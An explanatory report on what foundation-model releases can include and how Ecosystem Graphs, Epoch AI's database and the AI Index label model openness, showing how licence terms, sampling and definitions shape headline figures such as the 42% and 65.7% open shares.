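# How registries and transparency indices track the openness of foundation models, and where open-or-closed labels fail

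## What can be released with a foundation model

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Large language models, which read and write text, are the most familiar kind. Training produces a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, given suitable code and enough hardware. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to them, which is called API access. Others post the weights for the public to download. A model released that way has open weights, regardless of its licence or what else the developer withholds. A handful of developers also publish the training data, the code and the records of how they built the model.

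People call many foundation model releases "open" or "open source", but users can't tell from the label alone what came with the model. Registries and indices are meant to provide that information. Registries list models and record how the public can access each one, and indices score models or companies against set criteria. Governments, researchers and buyers rely on both. Registries and indices differ in what they count, and these differences are hard to understand without knowing what a developer could release.

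### One model from data to deployment

Olmo 3 is a family of language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, released the models in November 2025, along with material from nearly every stage of their development. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) calls this whole sequence of stages the "model flow".

Ai2 began by gathering text from crawled sources, converting a large collection of academic PDFs to plain text, and cleaning and deduplicating the result. This produced a pre-training data pool of 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The team then drew a data mix of about 6 trillion tokens from the pool for the model to train on. The pool and the mix are separate components because a mix can repeat some documents and leave others out. Outsiders need the mix to know what the model was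 trained on and the pool to test a different selection. Ai2 released both, along with the processing code and a 150-billion-token sample for groups with little computing power.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this stage, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents in a shorter stage. From these stages, a developer can release the training code, training logs, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through) and the final base model's weights.

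A base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further, which is called post-training. Ai2 first fine-tuned the model on example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally applied reinforcement learning, partly with tasks whose answers a program can check. Each step has its own dataset and checkpoint. Ai2 also released its evaluation code, including a tool for finding test questions in the training data.

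Developers can also release documentation. The most common form is a model card, a page describing a model's abilities and limits, and the fullest is a technical report. For *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Of these, 498 had a card, but only 376 had safety-specific fields.

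Deploying a model adds components that are not in the weights file. A commercial chat service, for example, may put a hidden system prompt, filters, web search and other tools between the user and the language model. Providers seldom document these components, although they affect what the user sees.

Few releases are as complete as Olmo 3. *Puro-2B* (2026) contrasts such "open-recipe" projects with Qwen, Gemma, Llama and other widely used families, whose developers publish the weights and enough implementation detail to evaluate and deploy a model, but not to reconstruct the training run.

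### Inspecting, adapting and reproducing

An outsider may want to inspect a model and how its developer made it, adapt the model, or reproduce it from its ingredients. The components differ in how useful they are for each purpose.

API access gives researchers the least. They can observe behaviour, which can settle whether some system is able to do a task at all, but Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that API access supports few other conclusions. A provider can change the model without notice. When researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on recognising prime numbers, scores for the March 2023 and June 2023 versions differed by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Outsiders also cannot separate the language model's contribution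 from that of the prompt and filters around it, or see the network's internal states.

Downloading the weights removes most of these obstacles. The user has a fixed version of the model and can read the full probability distribution over possible next tokens, study activity inside the network, and fine-tune the model (train it further on new data). However, the weights do not include a list of the data used to train the model.

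Open weights can reveal some information about the training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most books. But the researchers could extract nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from the book's opening words. Extraction can show that a particular book was in the training data, but it cannot show that a book was absent, since a model may train on a text without memorising it.

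Other researchers try to infer the training data from a model's weights. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and searches public text for documents that would produce a similar change. On a news-classification task, a model trained on the selected documents reached 80% accuracy, against 65% with randomly chosen documents and 88% for the expert benchmark. The method finds useful substitutes for the original dataset but does not recover it. *WARP* (2026) estimates the proportions of different kinds of text in a training mixture, with results on a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a very small model by present standards. Neither result comes close to an inventory of a multi-trillion-token corpus.

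That gap matters even to someone who cares only about behaviour. If a benchmark's questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory. Ettinger and colleagues point to reinforcement learning research that used open-weight models with undisclosed training data. When that data contained the test questions, rewards unrelated to correct answers could improve scores as much as rewards for correct answers, and researchers without the data could not directly check whether it did. Published data also makes possible tools such as *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which traces a model's outputs back to its training text.

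A description of the training data is a much weaker substitute for the data itself. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta says its training data includes public and licensed data and information from its own products, including public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with Meta AI. Readers can learn from this what kinds of data Meta uses, but they can't use it to check whether a given document was included or to train a model.

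Intermediate checkpoints show how a model changed during training, which final weights alone do not. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, but could follow the change stage by stage in only three, two from the OLMo family and one from Apertus, because their developers had released a checkpoint after each stage. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints per model to study the order in which skills appear during pre-training. Olmicro, a suite of five small models that Ai2 released on November 30, 2026, has 1,707 checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* suggests using them to find when an ability emerges or to resume training from a chosen point.

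People can adapt a model by resuming its training, and they can change more if they start from an earlier checkpoint. Ai2 argues in its *Olmo 3* announcement that many useful changes require adding specialised knowledge early in development, and that fine-tuning a finished model cannot fully replace this. The argument is plausible, though it supports Ai2's own practice.

Reproducing a model requires the data (or a recipe for reassembling it), the code and the exact settings, but not the weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reverses the usual pattern of releasing weights without recipes. The project published recipes and evaluation outputs for 48 training runs of one model type but had clearance to release weights only for 16 models of another type, so anyone who wants one of the 48 must train it again.

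Anyone with permission and the materials to reproduce a model must still pay for the computing. Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues estimate cost $2.75 million, assuming $2 per processor-hour. That figure mostly covers applying a recipe the team had already chosen. The smallest Olmicro model needs about a day of pre-training on a single eight-processor machine. Both models are reproducible in principle, but a university laboratory could realistically reproduce only the smaller one.

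### Licences

A licence may limit what people can do with a file even if anyone can download it. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, both originally written for software, allow use, modification and redistribution, including for profit, on light conditions such as keeping the licence notice. Chae and colleagues counted 223 models under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT among the 500 they studied. Non-commercial licences allow research and personal use but forbid commercial use.

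Restricted-use licences generally permit commercial use but exclude certain purposes or users. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) separates the terms Meta wrote for Llama and Google wrote for Gemma from the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), a family of shared templates that prohibit harmful applications.

Models with the same brand name can have different licences, and so can the code and weights of a single model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) lists Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but under a non-commercial research licence at 3 billion. Google released Gemma 2's code under Apache 2.0 and its weights under Google's own terms.

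Llama is the best-known restricted case. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets licensees use, copy, modify and redistribute the models free of charge, and gives them ownership of their own modifications. The conditions are these:

- Anyone who distributes the model, or a product containing it, must include the agreement and display the words "Built with Llama".
- Anyone who uses the model or its outputs to train or improve another model, and distributes that model, must start its name with "Llama".
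- If a company's products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before Llama 4's release, the company has no rights until Meta grants a separate licence, which Meta may refuse.
- Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy. If they breach the agreement, Meta may terminate it, and they must then delete the model.
- A licensee who sues anyone on the ground that Llama 4 or its outputs infringe the licensee's intellectual property loses the licence on the day of filing.

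The 700 million user threshold applies as of the release date, so a company that grows past it later keeps its rights. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits uses including spam, fake reviews and passing off the model's output as human work. It also withholds the licence for any multimodal Llama 4 model (one that handles images as well as text, for example) from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies based there. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 has the same attribution rule and user threshold.

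A licensee can still study the weights under these terms. The terms mainly affect adaptation and redistribution, and they restrict a hobbyist in Ohio, a start-up in Berlin and a large rival technology company quite differently.

### Why software's test does not carry over

Open source has a settled definition for software. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, maintains the definition and approves licences that meet it. A program is open source if its source code, which programmers can read, edit and use to rebuild the program, is available under an approved licence.

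A model has no single equivalent of source code. Paris, Moon and Guo observe in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) that code and data together generate the weights. Like a compiled program, the weights can't be read to see how the developer made them, so someone who cares about reproduction can reasonably call the data and training code the source. But people who want to change a model usually start from the weights, as they would from source code, so someone who cares most about adaptation can just as reasonably call the weights the source. Paris and colleagues hold that code and weights without documentation and training data do not secure the freedoms that open source promises, such as the freedom to study a system.

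The approved licences also fit model weights awkwardly. They are copyright licences, and Chae and colleagues doubt that copyright covers weights, since it requires a human author and no court has settled the point. A licence certainly covers a fine-tuned copy, but it may not cover a new model trained on the first one's outputs. A developer who licenses weights also cannot waive the claims of people who own rights in the training data.

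The sharpest disagreement is over whether developers should be able to restrict how a model is used, and more disclosure would not resolve it. OSI's software definition forbids restrictions on fields of endeavour, so Llama's terms fail it no matter how many components Meta releases. Chae and colleagues consider this ban a drawback of the software licences, because they want developers to be able to prohibit dangerous uses. They argue that Apache 2.0's broad grant of rights leaves no room for a separate usage policy such as the one Alibaba published for Qwen. Supporters of the OSI rule believe its purpose is to let people build what they want without the developer's approval.

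OSI published a separate definition of open-source AI in October 2024, but *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no settled consensus on how open-source principles apply to weights.

### From a ladder to a list

In February 2023 the researcher Irene Solaiman proposed treating release as a gradient rather than as a yes-or-no question, with hosted access and downloadable weights among its steps. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, drew on that proposal and set out seven levels, from fully closed (level 0) to fully open (level 6). The levels in between are paper publication, two grades of API access, and downloads with and without registration.

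Brammer called the gradient "necessarily reductive". For example, Mistral 7B is one of the two examples at its top level, although Mistral had not published the training data. A single scale also has no natural place for a project with public recipes and private weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) instead described openness component by component, and the Model Openness Framework turned the components into a formal list. The table below applies the same approach to the three uses, assuming the licence permits each one.

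| Component | Inspect | Adapt | Reproduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Yes: search it, check for test questions | Yes: change the data and retrain | Essential, unless a recipe can rebuild it |
| Description of the data | In outline | No | No |
| Data-processing and training code | Yes: the method | Yes, with data or weights | Essential |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Yes: how the model changed | Yes: resume from an earlier point | Useful for checking a rerun |
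| Final weights | Yes: behaviour and internals, not the data | Yes: fine-tune | Not needed, but useful for comparison |
| Evaluation code and results | Yes: check reported scores | Helps to measure changes | Helps to confirm a match |
| Documentation | Depends on detail | Helps | Only if it gives exact settings |

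## Ecosystem Graphs and its three access labels

A list of components is useful for examining a single release, but a regulator that wants to know how many foundation models the public can download needs a coarser measure that works for hundreds of models. Ecosystem Graphs, a registry that Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched in March 2023, gives each model an access field with three possible values: open, limited and closed.

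The registry was built mainly for purposes other than measuring openness. In *Ecosystem Graphs*, the post announcing the project, Bommasani, Liao and Liang listed questions they wanted the registry to answer, including which products would suffer if OpenAI's API went down and which video models a developer has permission to build on.

### The graph and its cards

The registry is a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node is a dataset, model or application, which the project calls an "asset". An arrow from one asset to another means the second depends on the first. For example, arrows run from LAION-5B, a dataset of captioned images, to the image generator Stable Diffusion, and from Stable Diffusion to Stable Diffusion Reimagine, an application that produces variations on a user's picture. Someone who finds a fault in LAION-5B can follow the arrows to the products that may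 have inherited it.

The arrows depend on what developers disclose. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gives no details of the training data, so the registry has no dataset to link to the model. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu et al., 2024), the paper describing the registry, uses the term "dark matter" for such assets, which must exist but have no public information about them.

Each node has an "ecosystem card", a form on which most fields take a short value and an optional explanation. For a model such as Stable Diffusion, the card begins with the name, the organisation, a description (generally quoted from the developer), a creation date and a link to the page that made the model public. Filling in the organisation field can require judgement. Researchers at LMU Munich, Heidelberg University and the company Runway trained Stable Diffusion, but the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *AI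 Foundation Models* (2023), a market review that used the registry's data, lists it under Stability AI.

The next fields cover how the developer built the model: its size, its dependencies, the estimated emissions from training, and quality control. Stable Diffusion's main dependency is LAION-5B, which the model's developers filtered before training. The card does not describe the training procedure, because the Stanford team thought a summary would be no more useful than a link to the developer's paper.

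The remaining fields concern what happens after release. They record access, the licence, intended and prohibited uses, whether the developer can monitor use, and whether users can report problems. Access and licence are separate because one can be open while the other is restrictive. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion, but its RAIL licence limits what they may do with it.

A model's card has no field for whether its training data is public. To find out, a reader has to follow the arrow from the model back to the dataset's own node and check the card there.

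### Open, limited and closed

Bommasani and colleagues explain the access field by its effect: access determines who can build on an asset. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, defined the three values for its own readers:

- Open models "can be freely accessed by anyone".
- Limited models offer "only partial access, such as via an API".
- Closed models are "kept completely internally to the developing organisation".

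"Closed" is narrower here than in ordinary use, where people often apply it to any model without public weights. The regulator's review uses the word in both senses. GPT-4, which OpenAI sells through an API, is a limited model under the definitions above but is closed in a later table of benchmark scores, where the only two labels depend mainly on whether the weights are available.

The limited label covers several different arrangements. The regulator describes customers who send prompts to a hosted model, rent a version fine-tuned on their own data, or run a developer's model on their own systems. Developers have also given weights to approved applicants. One of the ten Meta models in the regulator's table is labelled limited, although Meta was not then selling API access to its models. That entry probably refers to a model such as OPT, whose largest version Meta gave to researchers on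 request.

These differences greatly affect how much a user can inspect and adapt a model. A researcher with approved access to the weights can do much the same as someone who downloads an open model, and far more than an ordinary API customer. Yet the researcher's model and the customer's have the same label.

The open label is just as broad. EleutherAI, a research group, released its Pythia models with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Meta released Llama 2's weights under a restricted-use licence and withheld the training data. Both count as open, although Pythia is the only one an outsider could try to reproduce.

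At least one label in the regulator's data is hard to explain. Its table has four entries for Anthropic (an early group of research models, Claude Instant, Claude and Claude 2) and counts one as open, although Anthropic had not released the weights of any of them. The label may be a mistake, or an annotator may have taken "freely accessed by anyone" to include a free public chat website, such as the one Anthropic opened for Claude 2 in July 2023.

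### How an entry gets in

The Stanford team chooses most of the entries. Its members check new research papers every day and follow the blogs, social media accounts and press coverage of known developers. They can't enter everything they find, since Hugging Face alone had more than 150,000 models and 20,000 datasets when Bommasani and colleagues wrote their paper. They select assets that are socially salient, have an outsized impact, or represent a class the registry would otherwise lack, such as music models.

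Ecosystem Graphs acknowledges that salience is especially subjective, and the project generally accepts requests to add an asset. Representatives of the South Korean government, for example, contacted the project to improve coverage of Korean models that Western English-language media had missed.

A model family normally gets one node. Llama 3, for example, has a single entry for all its sizes, even though Meta released the largest version after the smaller ones. The team deliberately puts usefulness ahead of exactness, but it can split a node if a difference matters. A single node works badly for families whose models have different licences, such as Qwen2.5, because any one licence value would be wrong for part of the family.

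The registry has two values for missing information. Annotators enter "None" when they have looked for something and not found it, and "Unknown" when the information must exist but is not public. Every training run has an emissions figure, even if it is zero, so an undisclosed figure is "Unknown". A developer may never have written a model card, so a missing one is "None". Across the registry, many "Unknown" values suggest secrecy, while many "None" values suggest that developers have not yet adopted a practice.

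Annotators do not seem to have applied this rule strictly to licences. In the Competition and Markets Authority's extract, 84 of 160 models are listed with an unknown licence and only six with none. Sixty of the models were closed, and a company that keeps a model to itself has no need to license it, so under the rule many of those 84 should arguably be "none". The regulator also took "none" to mean that a developer had released a model without a licence, but an unsuccessful search for a licence cannot establish that.

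Outsiders can propose entries through a web form or by submitting a change to the project's GitHub repository, which keeps the full history of edits. A vetted maintainer reviews each change before it goes live, and every fact needs a public source that the maintainer considers reliable. This process can catch copying errors and unsupported claims, but the maintainers do not test whether a developer's account of its own model is true.

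### Labels that went out of date

An access label describes a model on the day someone checked it, and it can become wrong even if the model doesn't change. Google at first used PaLM, a large language model, only internally, and Anthropic's Claude was also closed before its public launch. Both became limited when their developers offered APIs in March 2023, the month the registry opened. Bommasani and colleagues noted in the registry's launch post that Google's announcement mattered because many of the company's internal models, including ones for robotics and medicine, depended on PaLM.

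With Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, the licence changed instead. Microsoft first released the weights for research use only and later put them under the MIT licence, which allowed companies to sell products built on the model. Anyone could download Phi-2 before and after, so its access value stayed the same. A user who filters the registry by access alone would miss the licence change.

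### What the 42% figure measures

In May 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority began its review of competition in foundation models. The authority first planned to build its own database, then decided to use Ecosystem Graphs. The Stanford team advised it on analysing the data and handling missing values. The 2024 AI Index, Stanford's annual report on AI trends, also used the registry.

According to Bommasani and colleagues, the regulator's main finding was that 42% of tracked models were released with open weights. The regulator's table, last updated on August 16, 2023, counts 160 models: 68 open, 60 closed, 31 limited, and one with no label (Bark, an audio model from Suno). The open models, including the doubtful Anthropic entry, make up 42.5% of the total.

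The percentage depends heavily on which models the team entered. Google and DeepMind, which the table lists separately, account for 51 of the 160 models and 40 of the 60 closed ones. Both published many papers about models they did not release, and a registry compiled from papers will include those models. Without their models, the open share would be 54%. If the team had entered everything on Hugging Face, the share would have been close to 100%.

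What counts as one model has a smaller effect on the open share. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow appears three times because two models that scored its answers during training have their own entries. Google's music generator MusicLM also appears three times, while Llama 2 appears once for all its sizes. Merging the entries for Sparrow, MusicLM and similar systems would raise the open share by only one or two percentage points.

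The figure also doesn't measure how much people used the open models. The regulator had no systematic data on users or revenue, and warned that many of the listed models were proofs of concept that might never earn money. The strongest models in its comparison were not open. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4 and the largest version of Llama 2 scored 68.9.

Licences narrow the choice further for a business. The regulator named four common licences that permit commercial use: Apache 2.0, MIT, BSD-3-Clause and BigScience RAIL. Only 54 of the 160 models had one of them. Another 16 had custom or other licences, which a business would need to read individually.

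The table does show that by August 2023, more than 30 organisations and collaborations had each released at least one prominent model that outsiders could download, so open weights were not limited to one or two companies. That is useful to a competition regulator asking whether new firms have something to build on. But 42% is not an estimate of the share of all foundation models with open weights, because the registry is not a random sample. Bommasani and colleagues warn that analyses of their data may overgeneralise and neglect the models they do not track.

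### Growth and upkeep

The registry held 262 assets in March 2023. The 2024 paper counts 568 from 117 organisations: 359 models, 112 datasets and 97 applications. The registry's team still did most of the maintenance, making weekly updates, and expected its own work to become increasingly inadequate. Developers released more than 50 assets in one week of May 2024. At that pace, the registry would have had to double in size within about 11 weeks to keep up. The team proposed that each major developer appoint someone to keep its entries current, which would spread the work but also give companies more influence over their own records.

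It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the registry in 2026. Code Maven's *stanford-crfm*, a third-party listing of the centre's code repositories, shows a change to Ecosystem Graphs on October 10, 2024, but the listing appears to date from about a week later, so it doesn't show whether work continued. Stanford CRFM's *Ecosystem Graphs*, the repository's introductory page, describes the registry as "an ongoing effort" but is undated. The registry's access labels may be out of date, so it is worth checking the developer's current release page and licence before using one.

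## Epoch AI's database and the AI Index counts

Ecosystem Graphs labels both a model under the MIT licence and a model under Meta's Llama terms as open. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, distinguishes them in its database, which classifies open weights by what the licence permits and has a separate field for training code. The AI Index, published by the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), took its access figures from Ecosystem Graphs in 2024 and has taken them from Epoch since 2025. The switch changed both the set of models counted and the meaning of "open", and the published percentages changed substantially.

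### Six access types and a field for code

Most columns in the database concern computing power, model size, training data and hardware. Two concern openness. The access field, as Epoch AI defines it, has six values:

- **Open weights (unrestricted):** the public can download the weights and use them freely.
- **Open weights (restricted use):** the public can download the weights, but the licence limits their use.
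- **Open weights (non-commercial):** the public can download the weights, but not for commercial use.
- **API access:** the public can use the model only through an API, and possibly also a hosted service.
- **Hosted access (no API):** the public can use the model only through a hosted service, such as a chat website.
- **Unreleased:** the public has no way to use the model.

A model with downloadable weights belongs in one of the three open-weights types even if its developer also sells API access. The API figures below therefore count only models that are available by API but not by download. Epoch has no separate type for a model whose weights go only to approved researchers. Such a model would be classed as limited in Ecosystem Graphs, but seems to be unreleased under Epoch's definitions.

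Epoch illustrates its fields with Llama 2 70B, the largest version of Meta's 2023 model. It labels the weights "restricted use" and the training code "unreleased". Meta published code for running Llama 2, but that code is not enough to repeat the training.

Epoch's documentation does not clearly define what counts as releasing code. The row for training code instead contains the explanation of the six access types, apparently by mistake. It is unclear, for instance, how Epoch would label a model whose developer published the fine-tuning scripts but not the pre-training code. The database also has no field for whether the training data is public, so a model could have the most open value in both fields and still be impossible to reproduce.

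Epoch has filled in the access field for 2,881 of its 3,731 models (77%) and the code field for 2,436 (65%). *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a student report from the University of Calgary, profiled a March 2026 download of 3,237 models, of which 77% had an access value and 71% a code value. The database has since grown by 494 models, but the number with a code value has risen by only 140.

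These percentages cover every model Epoch records. The AI Index uses only the models Epoch marks as notable. For recent years, those models have more complete access labels than the full database does.

### Which models are notable

Epoch has marked 1,128 of the 3,731 models as notable, and Epoch AI recommends that subset for data analysis. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the page that sets out the criteria, requires a model to meet at least one of these:

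- more than 5,000 citations;
- more than one million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark;
- historical significance;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater.

Epoch's staff can also add models they judge equally notable. The cost threshold is now well above $1 million. The highest training cost in Malik's download was about $388 million, and 1% of that is nearly $3.9 million.

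Epoch AI's pages give different citation thresholds for notability. The main data page still gives 1,000, as the *Epoch Database Guide* did in early 2024. The higher threshold on another page is probably the current rule, so some older papers would be notable under one page's threshold but not the other's.

The criteria also affect how open the notable models look. Papers take years to collect 5,000 citations, so a model from 2025 usually has to qualify through its cost, its users or its performance, all of which favor large companies. In 2025, 87 of the 95 notable models came from industry, including 19 from OpenAI. A falling share of models with public training code could partly reflect this difference in how old and new models qualify, as well as any change in what developers release.

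When a developer releases several sizes of a model, Epoch prefers to list the one that used the most computing power. The licence label then has to fit only one version, unlike in Ecosystem Graphs, where a single entry can cover a whole family. But the counts can miss smaller versions with more permissive licences.

### The counts for 2024 and 2025

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* used a copy of Epoch's data from February 12, 2026. API-only access was the most common type, accounting for 45 (47%) of the 95 notable models from 2025. Unrestricted open weights came second, with 26 models (27%) according to the labels on the report's chart. Eighty models (84%) came without training code, and four had open-source training code. The remaining 11 had code under restrictive terms or of unknown status.

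The same edition shows 98 notable models for 2024. Thirty (31%) were available only through an API, and 15 (15%) had unrestricted weights. Eighty (82%) came without training code.

The API-only share rose by 17 percentage points, and the share with unrestricted weights rose by 12. The number of models in all other categories, from restricted and non-commercial weights to unreleased models, fell from 53 to 24. Stanford HAI describes this as a continuing shift toward controlled access, but that description leaves out the increase in unrestricted weights.

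The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), has very different figures for 2024. It used a copy of the data from March 17, 2025, which included only 61 notable models from 2024. Of these, 20 (33%) were available only by API and 37 (61%) came without training code.

In the 2026 edition, the share of models without training code rises from 82% to 84% in one year. Comparing the headline figures from the two editions gives a larger increase, from 61% to 84%, but nearly all of it comes from changes in Epoch's data for 2024.

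Epoch adds prominent models within days but may take months to add others, so some growth in the 2024 total is unsurprising. But the total rose by 37 while the number without code rose by 43, so Epoch must also have relabelled or replaced some of the original entries. The 2025 figures may change as much, because they come from a copy made only six weeks after the year ended.

### Moving the cut-off

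None of Epoch's types is called simply "open", so anyone who wants a single percentage has to decide which types to count as open. The 2025 edition divides its 61 models from 2024 into 20 API-only, 11 restricted use, 10 unreleased, seven unrestricted, six non-commercial, five hosted without an API, and two unknown. The table shows how the percentage changes as the definition widens.

| What counts as open | Models out of 61 | Share |
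| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted weights only | 7 | 11.5% |
| Unrestricted or restricted-use weights | 18 | 29.5% |
| Any downloadable weights | 24 | 39.3% |
| Any public access, including APIs and chat websites | 49 | 80.3% |

The share of open models more than triples between the first row and the third, although the models and their licences are the same. The two models with unknown access could change the share much less. If both had downloadable weights, the third row's count would rise to 26 models, or 43%.

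The best cut-off depends on what someone wants to do. A researcher studying activity inside a network needs the weights and can usually work under a non-commercial licence, so all 24 models may be useful. A start-up that wants to sell a product has at most 18 to choose from, and must check the terms of 11 of those. Only seven are suitable for a company that won't accept any restrictions on use.

Even so, the rows are not strictly ordered by how much freedom they give users. Meta's terms exclude users based in the European Union from Llama 4's multimodal models, which fall under restricted use. An academic there could do more with a model under an ordinary non-commercial licence, even though "restricted use" sounds more open than "non-commercial".

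Epoch's data also contains a ready-made cut-off between open and closed. Malik found a yes-or-no column called "Open model weights?" beside the six-way field. Both have values for the same number of models. The column's name suggests that any downloadable weights count as a yes. After Malik merged and cleaned the files, 1,272 models had a yes, roughly half of those with a value. A user who relies on this column is applying the cut-off in the table's third row, perhaps without noticing that other cut-offs are possible.

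### The 65.7% figure

The AI Index's best-known figure on openness is older and comes from Ecosystem Graphs. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counted 149 foundation models released in 2023. Of these, 98 were open, 23 were limited and 28 were "no access", the report's name for the registry's closed label. The open share is 65.8%, which the report's highlights truncate to 65.7%.

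The chapter calls these models open and says they "fully release model weights". Stanford HAI's summary of the report for general readers calls them "open-source", meaning that anyone can freely use and modify them. But the chapter's example of an open model is Llama 2, whose licence restricts use. The summary uses Ecosystem Graphs' access label, which shows whether people can get a model, as if it showed what they may do with it.

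The term "released" is also loose, because the total includes 28 no-access models that only their developers could use, such as PaLM-E, a Google model for controlling robots. Without those 28 models, the open share would be 81%.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), a web summary of the following year's report, repeats the figure under an unrelated heading about research in China and the United States.

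The 65.7% also differs from the 42% that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority took from the same registry in August 2023, but both can be correct. The regulator counted every model then in the registry, while the AI Index counted only models from 2023. The open share was much lower in earlier years, at 9 of 27 models in 2021 and 32 of 72 in 2022.

Epoch's data for 2023 gives much lower shares. The 2026 edition of the AI Index shows 119 notable models for that year. By the labels on its chart, 22 had unrestricted weights and about 59 had downloadable weights of any kind. (The 2025 edition is less useful here, since access was unknown for 30 of its 105 models from 2023.)

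The AI Index's 65.7% and Epoch's 18% (22 unrestricted models) differ because they use different samples and different definitions of open. If open means any downloadable weights, the share is 66% in Ecosystem Graphs and about 50% in Epoch's data, so the change of sample accounts for roughly 16 percentage points. Counting only unrestricted weights lowers Epoch's share from about 50% to 18%, so the stricter definition accounts for about 31 points.

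The definition therefore matters about twice as much as the sample, though this split is approximate. The 16 points include any disagreements about how to label the same model, as well as two years of corrections to Epoch's data. The split might also differ if the definition were changed before the sample. Checking this would require dividing the 98 open models in Ecosystem Graphs by licence, which the AI Index did not do. If a larger share of them had permissive licences than of the open models in Epoch's sample, the definition would matter less.

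The different selection criteria help explain why the samples differ. Ecosystem Graphs' maintainers enter foundation models they consider salient or representative. The AI Index's list of leading organisations for 2023 includes Together and Hugging Face, companies that regularly publish weights. Many models with published weights are modified versions of existing ones and cost little to train, so they are unlikely to meet Epoch's criteria unless they set a record or attract a million users. Epoch's notable models also include systems that are not foundation models, such as AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems.

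Epoch's early guide credits Ecosystem Graphs, the Stanford registry, as a source of entries, so the two databases are not independent. The guide also describes a checkbox for models that the registry classed as foundation models. In principle, a researcher could use it to compare only foundation models across the two databases. In Malik's download, however, the checkbox had a value for only 76 of 3,237 models.

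The early guide has no access field, so Epoch must have labelled many of the 2023 models some time after their release. If a developer changed a licence in between, as Microsoft did with Phi-2, the label may reflect the later terms.

### From Epoch's definitions to the AI Index's

The AI Index also explained some of Epoch's categories imprecisely. The clearest case is hosted access, which in Epoch's data describes a model that people can use through a provider's service but not through an API. The main text of the 2025 AI Index matches this definition and gives Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro as an example. But a footnote on the same page explains hosted access as using computing resources over the internet, such as renting processors from Amazon Web Services.

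Where a model runs does not determine whether its weights are open. Llama 2, for example, still has open weights when someone downloads it and runs it on rented cloud hardware. The 2026 edition of the AI Index keeps the incorrect explanation in the footnote and drops the correct one.

Another footnote in the 2026 edition says open-weights models "share their architecture" at different levels of restriction. But developers often describe a model's architecture, the design of its network, in a paper without releasing the weights, so a reader who took the footnote literally could count an unreleased model as open. The same footnote says unrestricted models have no limits on redistribution. Even the MIT licence requires redistributed copies to include its notice, so "unrestricted" can only mean free of substantial restrictions.

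The definition of "restricted use" has a larger practical effect. The 2025 edition says these models have limitations "such as prohibiting commercial use or redistribution", and gives DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as its example. Epoch has a separate type for non-commercial licences. If restricted use also included bans on commercial use, the 18 models in the table's second row might not all be available to businesses.

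DeepSeek-V3's licence contains neither prohibition. DeepSeek states on the model's Hugging Face page that the series supports commercial use. The licence (DeepSeek, 2023) grants a free and irrevocable right to reproduce, modify and distribute the model, and explicitly allows other companies to host it and offer it to their own customers. Anyone who distributes the model must include the licence, mark modified files, keep the copyright notices and impose the same use restrictions on the next user.

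DeepSeek-V3 belongs in this category because of its use restrictions. They forbid all military use, harming minors, spreading false information to hurt others, and making fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights. A start-up could still build and sell a writing assistant on the model.

The restrictions also apply to models trained on DeepSeek-V3's outputs to perform similarly, because the licence defines these as derivatives. A developer who trains such a model must therefore pass the restrictions on. Epoch's label is correct, but the AI Index's explanation of it is wrong. The Index's 2026 edition improves the explanation by describing restricted use as "broader use with some conditions".

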